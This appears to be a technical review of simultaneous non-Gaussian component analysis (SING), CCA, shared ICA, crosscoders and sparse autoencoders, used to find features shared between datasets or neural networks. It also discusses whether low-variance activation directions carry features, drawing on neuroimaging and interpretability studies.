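Dropping the PCA step from the older pipeline would not work, because every canonical correlation would equal 1. Risk and Gaynanova's brain data have 996 people and more than 59,000 columns in each dataset, and the same problem occurs with network layers that have more neurons than there are samples. SING can keep every direction because it picks candidate components by non-Gaussianity before it compares scores.

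The older approach is still in use. *Multimodal neuroimaging reveals brain neurochemical disturbances associated with superoxide dismutase*, a schizophrenia study from January 2026, uses a variant of it to combine two kinds of brain image. The variant also steers the CCA step towards a blood measurement.

### Simulations with 48 people

In their first simulation, Risk and Gaynanova gave $X$ three non-Gaussian components, drawn as small images with 1,089 pixels, and $Y$ four, drawn as networks with 4,950 connections. Two components were joint. In each dataset, the non-Gaussian part had either a fifth or five times the variance of the noise. They ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

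The permutation test found the correct number of joint components in 397 of the 400 runs, and found three instead of two in the others. The accuracy of the components depended on the method:

| Signal in $X$ | Signal in $Y$ | Joint ICA | Multimodal CCA with joint ICA | SING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Weak | Strong | Better, except for the loadings of $X$ | Good for $Y$ only | Good |
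| Strong | Weak | Poor | Good for $X$ only | Good |
| Strong | Strong | Good | Good | Good |

A stronger penalty improved the scores, especially when one dataset was much noisier than the other, because the cleaner dataset then helped estimate the scores in the noisier one. The stronger penalty also made the loadings of $Y$ slightly less accurate. Averaging the scores from two separate fits worked less well when the noise levels differed, because it gave both datasets equal influence.

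The weak components together held about a sixth of the variance, and the joint ones alone held 9% to 16%. The CCA pipeline lost them because it kept only three principal directions of $X$ and four of $Y$, the true numbers of non-Gaussian components, and most of those directions captured noise. A 99% variance cut would probably have kept more than 30 directions in each dataset. That would have caused a different problem, because with 48 people, CCA returns forced correlations of 1 once the directions kept from the two datasets total more than 47. The simulation therefore shows the harm of a very severe cut in a small sample.

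The second simulation is closer to the case of low-variance shared features. It again had 48 people, but 59,412 columns in $X$ and 71,631 in $Y$, with 12 non-Gaussian components in each. Risk and Gaynanova took the loadings from components they had estimated in real brain data. The two joint components together explained only 0.14% of the variance in $X$ and 0.21% in $Y$. SING found the correct number of joint components at all three significance levels, and its brain maps looked the same as the true ones. Both older methods missed the joint loadings and showed features from individual components instead.

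This is clear evidence that SING can recover joint components with very little variance if its model is right. But both simulations drew their data from that model, with strongly non-Gaussian loadings, identical scores in the two datasets and noise that left the signal recoverable.

### A memory task and scans at rest

The real data came from 996 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. One dataset recorded how much more active each of 59,412 cortical locations was in a demanding memory task than in an easy one. In the demanding task, people pressed a button if a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier. The other dataset held the correlation between the resting activity of each pair of 379 brain regions, for a total of 71,631 pairs.

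Risk and Gaynanova first estimated 995 components in each dataset, the largest possible number. Because different starting points can lead to different solutions, they ran each fit from 100 starting points, took the best solution and kept only the components that reappeared in at least 75 runs. This left 156 components in the task data and 611 in the resting data. They found 30 joint pairs with the permutation test. When they repeated the process with another 100 starting points, they found 32 joint pairs, and 26 joint components matched closely between the two batches.

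The joint fit took 17 hours. Most of the computation went into the separate fits, which averaged 2.2 hours per starting point for the task data and 1.5 hours for the resting data. Two batches of these fits total about 740 hours, although they can run in parallel.

The number of joint components also depended on the significance level. Relaxing it from 1% to 5% raised the counts from 30 and 32 to 35 and 40. Risk and Gaynanova explain that the matched correlations fall off gradually, so no obvious cutoff separates joint components from individual ones. They recommend keeping only components that recur across two sets of starting points, and accept that this may discard some real ones.

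The 26 joint components held 2.3% of the variance in the task data and 2.4% in the resting data. Risk and Gaynanova take this as a sign that SING finds information that variance-based methods miss. But the data had 995 dimensions, so 26 components of average size would hold 2.6%. The joint components were therefore only slightly smaller than average, and a typical joint component was only slightly smaller than a typical individual one. Their small total share alone doesn't show that PCA would have removed them.

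### Whether the scores are really shared

Before the penalty, the matched scores had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.34, so the two members of a pair shared 3% to 12% of their variance. After the penalised fit, every correlation was at least 0.99.

The higher figure is not evidence that the datasets share anything. Each whitened dataset has 995 dimensions, so both can produce any set of scores with mean zero. Even unrelated datasets can have 995 identical sets of scores that meet the orthogonality constraints. The penalty was also strong. Raising 30 correlations from at most 0.34 to 0.99 lowers the summed chordal distance by about 52 or more. With $\rho$ at a tenth of the joint components' total Jarque–Bera value, this lowers the penalty by over five times that total. Nearly equal scores would therefore improve the objective even if the joint loadings became completely Gaussian. With only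 two joint components, as in the simulations, the same rule gives a much milder penalty.

The evidence for a link comes from the correlations before the penalty, which are unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between two unrelated sets of scores for 996 people has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Pairing each of 156 columns with each of 611 gives 95,316 correlations, and the strongest would exceed roughly 0.17 in one shuffle out of 100. The weakest match that passed the test is at that limit, and the strongest is twice as high.

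Apart from chance, the low correlations have two possible explanations. The true scores may be identical, as the model assumes, with errors in the separate fits hiding the agreement. Or the true scores may be only weakly related, in which case the final fit exaggerates what the two datasets share. SING can't represent partial agreement, because it treats each component as either joint, with the same scores in both datasets, or individual. Repeating the fit from new starting points doesn't show which explanation is right, because every run uses the same people and scans.

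SING also showed no clear advantage when Risk and Gaynanova used the joint scores to predict an outside measurement, fluid intelligence, as measured by a test of abstract reasoning. The strongest SING component had a $t$ statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 5.13, and joint ICA had a component with 5.10. The best component from multimodal CCA with joint ICA reached 11.34 with its task scores and 7.62 with its resting scores. If each regression used all 996 people and 26 scores, the SING component explained about 2.6% of the variation left by the other components, compared with about 12% for the CCA pipeline's task scores and 6% for its resting scores.

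Risk and Gaynanova base their case on where the loadings lie in the brain. For the SING component most related to fluid intelligence, the task map highlights a small patch near the top of the left hemisphere's inner surface, and the largest loadings in the resting data involve the connections of a region in the same place. They judged by eye that 25 of the 26 components showed some correspondence of this kind, although SING has no information about where the columns lie in the brain. The joint ICA components showed little correspondence. The CCA pipeline's components often showed it early in the ranking but not later.

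This is good evidence that the matches are not accidental, because unrelated components would seldom highlight the same one of 379 regions. It is weaker evidence that the matched components reflect brain function. For example, both datasets could show a difference in a region because it lined up less well across people's scans. Risk and Gaynanova find that the highlighted regions overlap with those the memory task activates, which suggests a link to the task, and they propose repeating the analysis with other tasks to test this.

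The CCA pipeline predicted intelligence better than SING, but this doesn't refute SING, because a score can predict intelligence well without reflecting anything that two datasets share. Risk and Gaynanova also suspect that the older methods combine neighbouring regions with different functions, while SING's smaller patches are more specific. Still, the older pipeline could predict behaviour after discarding low-variance directions, and SING's extra directions did not improve prediction in this test.

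### Gaussian components and outliers

SING treats everything Gaussian as noise, even if two datasets share it perfectly. Suppose a joint component affects every brain location a little, with loadings that follow a bell curve. Its Jarque–Bera value is then zero, so the separate fits do not favor it and the matching step never compares its scores, however much data there is. CCA could detect the same component with enough people and few enough columns.

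Because the Jarque–Bera statistic depends on fourth powers, it can also be higher for a component with one faulty measurement than for a real component spread over the whole brain. If one location out of 60,000 has a value of 30 standard deviations and the rest are Gaussian, the statistic is about 36. It is only 1.8 for a component whose loadings follow a Laplace distribution, a common heavy-tailed shape.

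Risk and Gaynanova support their estimates with theory in which the number of columns grows while the number of people stays fixed. The theory treats the columns as independent samples and assumes that moments up to the eighth are finite. Neighbouring brain locations have similar values, so the 59,412 columns contain less information than that many independent ones would. Risk and Gaynanova acknowledge that treating columns as samples is nonstandard, but point out that thousands of neuroimaging studies have also measured non-Gaussianity across locations.

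### Later extensions

Zhao, Matteson and colleagues (2022) extended LNGCA to the scans of groups of people in *Group linear non-Gaussian component analysis with applications to neuroimaging*. Wang, Gaynanova and Risk recommend the paper's tests for the number of components when neighbouring locations have similar values, though these tests are slower than the default in their own package. The package can analyse a reduced version of the brain simulation in about 20 seconds. Version 0.1.3, listed as *Simultaneous Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, dates from January 2025.

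Risk and Gaynanova also wanted a version with exact zeros in the loadings, which would make brain maps easier to read. *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging* (2025) produces such zeros for one dataset at a time. On artificial images, its sparse ICA recovered the sources more accurately than 11 other ICA algorithms, then found separate networks in marmoset brains.

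Other methods also split two datasets into shared and individual parts. One of the best known, Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE), chooses directions by variance. *FiGuRO* (2026) describes an alternative, ShIndICA (Pandeva and Forré, 2023), which, like SING, looks for sources that are as non-Gaussian as possible.

SING handles only two datasets, a limitation Risk and Gaynanova acknowledge. Independent vector analysis, an extension of ICA, handles any number. It models each dataset as a mixture of its own sources, each of which can depend on its counterparts in the other datasets. *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, gives the conditions under which the sources are identifiable. Several sources can be Gaussian, unlike in ordinary ICA. With two datasets, two shared Gaussian sources can be separated if one is more strongly correlated across the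 datasets than the other. CCA uses the same difference to separate its canonical directions, so methods that use correlation across datasets can recover shared Gaussian features that SING would treat as noise.

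## Adapting joint non-Gaussian decomposition to activations

On activation matrices, inputs would replace SING's people, and neurons would replace its brain locations. But a brain study has few people and very many locations, while researchers can usually run far more inputs through a network than a layer has neurons. Transposing the matrices doesn't help, because the rows would then be neurons, which aren't matched one to one across networks.

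### Running SING unchanged

Algebra alone shows what goes wrong. Let $X$ hold the activations of $p$ neurons on $n$ inputs, with at least as many inputs as neurons. SING first subtracts the row and column means. The row step removes the layer's average activation on each input, so a shared feature that raises all neurons equally disappears immediately. The centred matrix has rank $p-1$ at most. Assume it reaches this rank, and write it as $X=USV^\top$. Whitening across inputs then cancels the singular values:

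$$L_xX=\sqrt p\,UV^\top.$$

A loading pattern is $s^\top=u^\top L_xX$, where $u$ is a unit vector in the span of $U$. The columns of $V$ form an orthonormal basis for all lists of $p$ numbers that sum to zero. The pattern $s$ can therefore be any list with mean zero and variance one, so SING searches the same set of patterns for every network of width $p$, whatever its activations are.

The most non-Gaussian of these patterns single out one neuron. Neuron $j$ gets the value $\sqrt{p-1}$ and every other neuron gets $-1/\sqrt{p-1}$, so that

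$$\text{skewness}=\frac{p-2}{\sqrt{p-1}},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=p-5+\frac{1}{p-1}.$$

A pattern confined to one neuron has the highest skewness and excess kurtosis that any list of $p$ numbers can have. With 4,096 neurons, these are 64 and 4,091, which gives a Jarque–Bera statistic of about 3.35 million. A pattern spread evenly over 1% of the neurons has a statistic of only about 1,880.

The corresponding scores are $m=Xs/p=x_j/\sqrt{p-1}$, where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of the centred matrix. They are the neuron's activations relative to the layer average, scaled by a constant. SING also requires its patterns to be uncorrelated. Two single-neuron patterns have a correlation of $-1/(p-1)$, or about $-0.0002$ here, so the fit has to adjust them very slightly. SING then pairs scores across datasets by correlation, so this step comes close to pairing individual neurons.

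Neuron matching misses features that are spread over many neurons, though it is a reasonable way to compare networks. For example, if one network has a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and a second network has a random rotation of the same activations, all the canonical correlations equal 1. But a typical neuron's best match in the other network has a correlation of only about 0.06.

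The penalised final fit changes this only if the penalty is strong. With one component per network, the recommended penalty can outweigh at most a fifth of the total Jarque–Bera value, so in a wide layer each pattern keeps at least 87% of its squared length on one neuron. With more than five joint pairs, the penalty can outweigh the whole total. The fit then moves towards the weighted sums that match best. For a single pair, the best match is the first canonical correlation of the centred activations.

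Using fewer inputs than neurons gives the data some influence on the result, but chance patterns can still outrank real ones. If the activations are pure Gaussian noise and $u$ points along the whitened column of one neuron, that neuron's loading is about $\sqrt n$, which by itself adds about $n^2/p$ to the excess kurtosis. With 4,096 neurons and more than about 630 inputs, such chance patterns have higher excess kurtosis than a real pattern spread over 1% of the neurons. In the 48-person simulations by Risk and Gaynanova, $n^2/p$ is at most about 2, and in their task data it is about 17. The second figure is rough because neighbouring brain locations are not independent. Keeping $n^2/p$ below 1 with 4,096 neurons would require fewer than 64 inputs.

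### Taking inputs as the samples

A better adaptation measures non-Gaussianity over the inputs, since a feature is a list of values over inputs. Let $Z_X$ and $Z_Y$ be the two activation matrices after ordinary whitening, with one row per input. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the candidate features are $Z_Xu$ and $Z_Yv$, and their correlation is $u^\top Kv$, where $K$ is the matrix whose singular values are the canonical correlations. SING's objective becomes

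$$-\sum_l f(Z_Xu_l)-\sum_l f(Z_Yv_l)+2\rho\sum_l\left[1-(u_l^\top Kv_l)^2\right],$$

to be minimised with the $u_l$ perpendicular to each other and the $v_l$ too. For simplicity, the sums here include only shared features.

With $\rho=0$, the non-Gaussian fits to the two networks are separate. With a very large $\rho$, the last sum dominates, and the canonical directions minimise it. If several canonical correlations are equal, applying the same rotation to their directions in both networks leaves that sum unchanged, so the first two terms determine which rotation is best.

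This version needs many inputs if it searches a whole layer. The calculation for accidental single-neuron patterns applies with the roles of neurons and inputs exchanged, so in Gaussian noise a direction that singles out one input has an excess kurtosis of about $p^2/n$. With 4,096 neurons and 50,000 inputs that is 335, compared with 95 for a real feature that is on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest. The real feature has the higher excess kurtosis only with more than about 175,000 inputs.

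A search restricted to 100 directions is much easier, with $100^2/50{,}000=0.2$. It therefore makes sense to use CCA to find the shared directions first, and then use non-Gaussianity only among them. Two published models give conditions under which such a separation is unique.

### Non-Gaussian CCA

*Beyond CCA* (2016) starts from a probabilistic reading of CCA, in which both datasets contain the same sources plus noise of their own:

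$$x=D_x\alpha+\varepsilon_x,\qquad y=D_y\alpha+\varepsilon_y.$$

$x$ and $y$ would be two networks' activations on one input, $\alpha$ the values of the shared features, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_y$ everything private to each network. The shared features are independent of one another and of both noise terms, which are also independent of each other. Noise may be correlated within a network and may have any variance, so the model allows a shared feature to have much lower variance than the private directions.

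If everything is Gaussian, the data determine $D_x$ and $D_y$ only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, so one can find the space that the shared features span but not the individual features. *Beyond CCA* proves that if at most one source is Gaussian, two datasets are enough to determine both matrices apart from the order and scale of their columns. The order is the same in both, so matching columns give the same feature's direction in each network.

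The estimation method shows where the extra information comes from. It computes the cross-covariance of $x$ and $y$ several times, each time with different weights on the cases. The weights have the form $e^{t\cdot z}$, where $z$ stacks $x$ and $y$ and $t$ is a chosen vector. Private noise drops out of every such matrix because it is independent across the datasets, which leaves

$$C(t)=D_x\,H(t)\,D_y^\top,$$

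with $H(t)$ diagonal. At $t=0$ all cases count equally, and $C(0)$ is the ordinary cross-covariance. Reweighting doesn't change the variance of a Gaussian source, so for Gaussian sources $C(t)$ always equals $C(0)$ and gives no new information. For non-Gaussian sources the entries of $H(t)$ change by different amounts. In the simplest case, where all the matrices are square and invertible,

$$C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}=D_x\,H(t)\,H(0)^{-1}D_x^{-1},$$

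and the eigenvectors of this product are the columns of $D_x$. With real data, *Beyond CCA* combines many choices of $t$, because each estimated matrix contains sampling error.

The independence assumption may be the hardest to meet in a network. A feature for dogs and a feature for fur will usually be active on the same photographs, and the uniqueness theorem applies only to independent sources.

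### Shared ICA

Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, developed a related model for people who watch the same film or hear the same sounds. For each of $m$ people,

$$x_i=A_i(s+n_i),\qquad n_i\sim N(0,\Sigma_i).$$

The components $s$ are independent and the same for everyone, and each person has an invertible mixing matrix $A_i$. The noise $n_i$ is Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, and includes both measurement error and real differences between people. For networks, $x_i$ would be the activations of the $i$-th network, and the stimuli shared across people would correspond to inputs shared across networks.

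The main results require at least three datasets. Richard and colleagues also prove uniqueness for two, but under stronger conditions. The three-dataset requirement is easier to meet with neural networks than in a brain laboratory, because researchers can train a third network from another random seed.

Even if some or all components are Gaussian, the model is unique, apart from order and sign, as long as no two Gaussian components have the same noise variance in every dataset. For example, we can separate two Gaussian features if one network represents the first more noisily than the second. But features that all the networks share almost perfectly have almost no noise in any network, so we can tell them apart only if they are non-Gaussian.

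Multiset CCA, the usual extension of CCA to several datasets, collects all the covariances into one large matrix and computes its eigenvectors. It recovers the components exactly if the leading eigenvalues are all different. This condition is stricter than the one that makes the model's components unique. For example, if one feature has noise variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in three networks and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, their eigenvalues are equal and multiset CCA can't separate them, even though the model's components are unique.

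Sampling error makes nearly equal eigenvalues a problem too. Suppose two networks share two features with true canonical correlations of 0.95 and 0.94, so that the relevant part of $K$ is diagonal with those entries, and sampling adds an error of 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The estimated directions then turn by 32 degrees. Each one has a correlation of 0.85 with one feature and 0.53 with the other, although the mean of the two canonical correlations is still exactly 0.945.

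Richard and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with three datasets and two components. When they made the gap between the eigenvalues small, even a small error could mix the components completely. The space spanned by all the shared components is much more stable, so they keep that space and choose the rotation within it that makes the components as uncorrelated as possible in every dataset at once. This correction, called ShICA-J, is fast but uses only covariances. A slower method, ShICA-ML, also uses non-Gaussianity by fitting a moderately heavy-tailed distribution to the components.

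In simulations with five datasets and four components, the results depended on what distinguished the components:

| Components | Multiset CCA | ShICA-J | ShICA-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, with different noise levels | Separates them, but needs many more samples | Separates them | Separates them |
| Non-Gaussian, with equal noise levels | Fails | Fails | Separates them |
| Half of each kind | Fails | Fails | Separates them |

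ShICA-ML also did best on brain recordings. It gave the most consistent components when 100 people received the same stimulus repeatedly. It was also the most accurate at predicting some people's brain activity from other people's, in recordings not used to fit it.

The model estimates as many components as there are sensors, so Richard and colleagues recommend reducing each dataset first, typically with PCA. In the repeated-stimulus experiment, they cut 102 sensors to 10 principal components per person. This brings back the step that can lose shared features. The model also has to treat private directions as Gaussian noise on nominally shared components, but a network's private features may be far from Gaussian.

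### What CCA already finds

With enough inputs, neither model is needed to keep a low-variance feature that two networks share. Full CCA does not depend on a feature's variance, so it keeps the feature as long as the activations are not truncated.

Non-Gaussianity becomes useful when networks share several low-variance features. Suppose two networks each have private directions with variances of 90 and 9, and share two features, $f$ and $g$, each with a variance of 0.5. PCA with a 99% threshold keeps only the private directions, so SVCCA gives a similarity of 0. Full CCA gives correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its first two directions span exactly the space of $f$ and $g$. But it may return scaled versions of $f+g$ and $f-g$ instead of $f$ and $g$, because they are equally correlated across the networks. If $f$ and $g$ are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, each has an excess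 kurtosis of 95, compared with 47.5 for the equal mixtures, so rotating towards higher kurtosis separates them. If both are Gaussian, every rotation has the same kurtosis and this method can't separate them, but CCA still detects that the networks share two dimensions.

The rotation leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, so it doesn't affect the similarity score, which measures how much two layers share. It may still help a lot in identifying which features they share.

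Brain studies also need non-Gaussianity because they have far more columns than people, which makes every canonical correlation equal 1. Networks don't have this problem when there are more inputs than neurons in the two layers combined. In that case, SING's objection to PCA still applies, but researchers can use CCA to search for shared directions.

### Crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders

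Interpretability researchers already use a different kind of joint decomposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few features in a large learned set, called a dictionary. Because most features are inactive on most inputs, their values are strongly non-Gaussian. Unlike CCA and the two models above, a sparse autoencoder can also learn more features than the layer has neurons.

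Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to several layers or models at once. Their crosscoder reads the activations $a^l$ of all of them, computes one list of feature values $f_i$ and rebuilds each set of activations with its own decoder. For each input, the loss is

$$\sum_l\lVert a^l-\hat a^l\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert W^l_i\rVert,$$

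where $W^l_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the $l$-th set and $\beta$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A feature counts as the same in two models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its directions differ. This is close to the notion of a shared feature in CCA.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, from before and after fine-tuning. They used the lengths of the decoder directions to classify between 4,000 and 5,000 features as belonging only to the earlier version, a similar number only to the later one, and the rest to both. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders similarly to track features through one model's training.

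They also point out that SVCCA isn't invariant to how a network packs features together when it has more features than neurons. Two networks could each represent the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons but overlap them differently. No linear map would then turn one set of activations into the other, and canonical correlations would understate what the networks share.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) imposes more sharing. Each training step picks one of three image models (DinoV2, SigLIP or a standard vision transformer) at random, encodes its activations into feature values, and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct all three models' activations from those values. Features from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, and more than 1,000 of the dictionary's 6,144 features fired about equally often in all three.

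Thasarathan and colleagues report that the features that contribute most to reconstruction also tend to fire most often in all three models on the same input. The correlation was 0.63 across all features and 0.89 among those that fired in all three at once more than 1,000 times. Both measures rise automatically with how often a feature fires, so the correlation may not show that shared features usually have high variance. Thasarathan and colleagues also explain that training favours features that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most.

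Another approach trains a separate sparse autoencoder for each model and then pairs the features, much as SING's first steps do. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) paired features of two Gemma-2 language models by the correlation of their activations, then compared the paired dictionaries with SVCCA. Similarity peaked at 0.73 between middle layers, while random pairings averaged at most 0.034.

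Separate training itself introduces differences. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, only 44% to 68% of features recurred when training was repeated on the same activations with another random seed. Joint training avoids the pairing problem but can make features look more shared than they are. *fmxcoders* reports that crosscoder features whose decoder directions are spread evenly over many layers are driven, on average, by only one or two of those layers. Features exclusive to one model are also hard to trust. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues find in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to fire often and for several unrelated reasons.

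### Why squared error neglects small features

All these dictionaries learn by reducing reconstruction error, so they again favor high-variance directions. Leaving out a direction with variance $\lambda$ raises the expected squared error by at most $\lambda$. In the earlier three-direction example, a dictionary that omits the shared feature still explains 99.5% of the variance in both networks.

The comparison with CCA is exact for a linear dictionary without a sparsity penalty, because PCA on the two activation matrices placed side by side then gives the best joint reconstruction. In the three-direction example, the private directions have variances of 90 and 9.5 in each network, and the shared direction has a combined variance of 1, so it ranks last of the five. If each network's activations are whitened first, a direction pair with canonical correlation $\rho_i$ has a combined variance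 of $1+\rho_i$, and a private direction has a variance of 1. The shared direction then has a variance of 2 and ranks first. Joint reconstruction of whitened activations therefore ranks directions as CCA does.

Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations so that all layers contribute comparably. But this rescaling multiplies every direction in a layer by the same number, so a feature with 0.5% of the layer's variance before still has 0.5% afterwards.

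The sparsity penalty adds another threshold. Take a feature that contributes an amplitude $a_X$ to one network and $a_Y$ to the other whenever it is active, and suppose that it doesn't overlap with other features. Minimising the crosscoder loss gives reconstructed amplitudes of

$$\max\left(0,\;a_X-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\max\left(0,\;a_Y-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\right).$$

With amplitudes of 1 and 0.1 and $\beta=0.3$, these are 0.85 and 0. The crosscoder would show the feature as exclusive to the first network, although both contain it. The only relevant counts, from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, don't fit this simple prediction. A stronger penalty gave fewer features exclusive to one of two layers of a language model, but it also cut the number of active features per input from about 2,700 to 63.

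The same paper gives the clearest evidence that a high share of variance explained can hide large errors. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, one principal component holds about 99.9% of the activation variance. A sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

The highest-variance direction also dominates joint dictionaries. The paper's crosscoders were trained on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, including two identical copies of one layer. Only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred under another random seed. Setting aside the first principal component during training and adding it back later raised this to 83% to 93%, and reduced the unexplained share of the variance outside that component from 35–45% to 27–31%. Rescaling each input as a whole didn't help.

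### Whitening before training

Whitening seems the natural remedy, and two groups have tried it on dictionaries for single models. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training. They tested how accurately the single best feature predicted the answer to each of 35 yes-or-no questions about a text. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 81% for both types of autoencoder they used, while variance explained fell by about four percentage points. They suspect that the dictionary uses some of its capacity on directions that contain only noise.

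However, they convert the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error, so an error in a whitened direction still counts in proportion to that direction's original variance $\lambda$. With a penalty on the size of the feature values, this training may even be more likely to drop small features than ordinary training is. In the simple case of one feature that doesn't overlap with others, ordinary training drops the feature if its amplitude $\sqrt\lambda$ is below $\beta/2$. Training with whitening and this loss drops it if $\lambda$ is below $\beta/2$. If one feature has a hundredth of another's variance, the largest penalty at which it is kept is then a hundredth of the other's, compared with a tenth in ordinary training. The better accuracy therefore probably has some other cause, such as easier optimisation, which Sarawatula and Klindt also propose.

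*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tests whitening, apparently computing the training error on the whitened values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening lowered the error outside the first principal component by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for setting that component aside. Whitening lowered the error by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and raised it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

The two remedies probably performed alike in Qwen because they did nearly the same thing. To keep the whitening stable, the experiment added a ten-thousandth of the largest variance to every direction's variance. The 3,583 directions other than the dominant one have on average about three ten-millionths of the largest variance, far below that constant, so whitening left a typical one with a variance of about 0.003 and the dominant direction with 1. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant,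 an average direction ended up with about half the variance of the largest. But even there, a direction with a millionth of the largest variance would reach only 0.01. The reported error again weights directions by their original variance, so the error would hardly change if the dictionary began to capture such a direction.

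## What low-variance directions of activations contain

Defenders of truncation expect low-variance directions to contain mostly noise, while critics expect them to contain features. They dispute whether these directions carry information about the input, whether the network uses that information, and whether a second network carries it too. The answers can differ, since a network may rely on a direction that no other network has, and two networks may share a direction that neither uses. Whether truncation harms a comparison depends only on whether the networks share the directions it removes.

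### Features that networks learn equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several unrelated features of each input, all equally important for the task. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two yes-or-no outputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network produced both without error on new data.

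In the layer before the output, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). When the 2024 team kept only the first two principal components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. When they dropped the leading components instead, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. Training a network on more easy features moved the hard one into lower-variance components.

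The network also used the smaller feature. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction that separates odd sums from even ones. This flipped the network's hard answer on every input and left its easy answers unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large.

Keeping enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance would not have lost this feature. The dropped components hold at most 1% of the variance, so they can contain at most a fifth of a feature that explains 5%. The risk of losing features grows with their number. Suppose all of a layer's variance comes from 1,000 unrelated features at right angles to each other, and half of them have ten times the variance of the others. The total variance is then 5,500 times that of a weak feature, so dropping the last 1% removes 55 of the 500 weak features.

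The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. A hard feature also has more possible encodings, which spread its variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when the team trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

Rare features also took up less variance than common ones, partly because a feature that shifts the activations by a fixed distance on a share $q$ of inputs contributes variance in proportion to $q(1-q)$. A feature active on 1% of inputs therefore has 4% of the variance of an equally large feature active on half of them.

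The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. It appeared just before the output in transformers trained on letter sequences and in plain convolutional networks, which represented an object's colour more strongly than its shape. But residual networks, whose layers add their results to their inputs, represented shape more strongly in pictures of single objects, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly. Variance is therefore a poor measure of how well a network has learned a feature, and difficulty alone doesn't predict which features will have low variance.

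### Removing small components

How much a network suffers when it loses a direction depends on more than variance. Suppose the values along a direction have mean zero and variance $\lambda$, and the network's loss has curvature $h$ along it. If first-order effects average out, replacing these values by their mean raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,h\lambda.$$

PCA ranks directions by their variance $\lambda$ alone. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance matters just as much if later layers make the loss a hundred times as sensitive to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to SliceGPT, a method that shrinks language models by deleting trailing principal directions. SliceGPT's criterion measures the activation energy that a deletion discards, but not how later layers amplify or weaken the change.

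Low-variance directions often matter little in image classifiers. The BERT deletion test and the 2017 experiment with 25 of 512 directions both suggested that networks can lose many directions with little effect on performance, and vision transformers give similar results. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) reduced the number of dimensions in the image vectors of several vision transformers and trained a linear classifier on what remained. They chose which directions to keep either by variance, using PCA, or by agreement with a smaller transformer, using CCA. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs for a base-size and a large transformer. In the rows that keep all directions, the CCA results come from pairing each transformer with one at least as wide.

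| Transformer | Directions kept | Raw vectors or leading principal components | CCA directions, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 768 (all) | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| Base | 384 | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Base | 192 | 65.8% | 69.9% |
| Large | 1,024 (all) | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| Large | 768 | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| Large | 384 | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Large | 192 | 78.1% | 76.3% |

Dropping the lower-variance half of the base model's principal components reduced its performance by 0.2 percentage points. Keeping fewer than a fifth of the large model's directions reduced its performance by only 1.5 points.

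In Lewis and colleagues' results, CCA usually gives higher accuracy than selection by variance, but most of its advantage seems to come from whitening. They conclude that agreement between models is a better guide than variance to which directions to keep. But when all directions are kept, CCA only rotates and rescales the vectors, which adds no information, and the base model still gains 6.1 points. The choice of partner model hardly matters in that case, since a small transformer reached 68.4% with either of two larger ones. Compared with each method's own accuracy when all directions are kept, selection by agreement loses more than selection by variance at every size.

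Whitening may help because it magnifies class information in low-variance directions, which a classifier trained by gradient descent would otherwise learn slowly. But it also scales up the base model's vectors from length 1 to about 28, which speeds up all learning. Whitening the leading principal components as well would make the comparison fairer.

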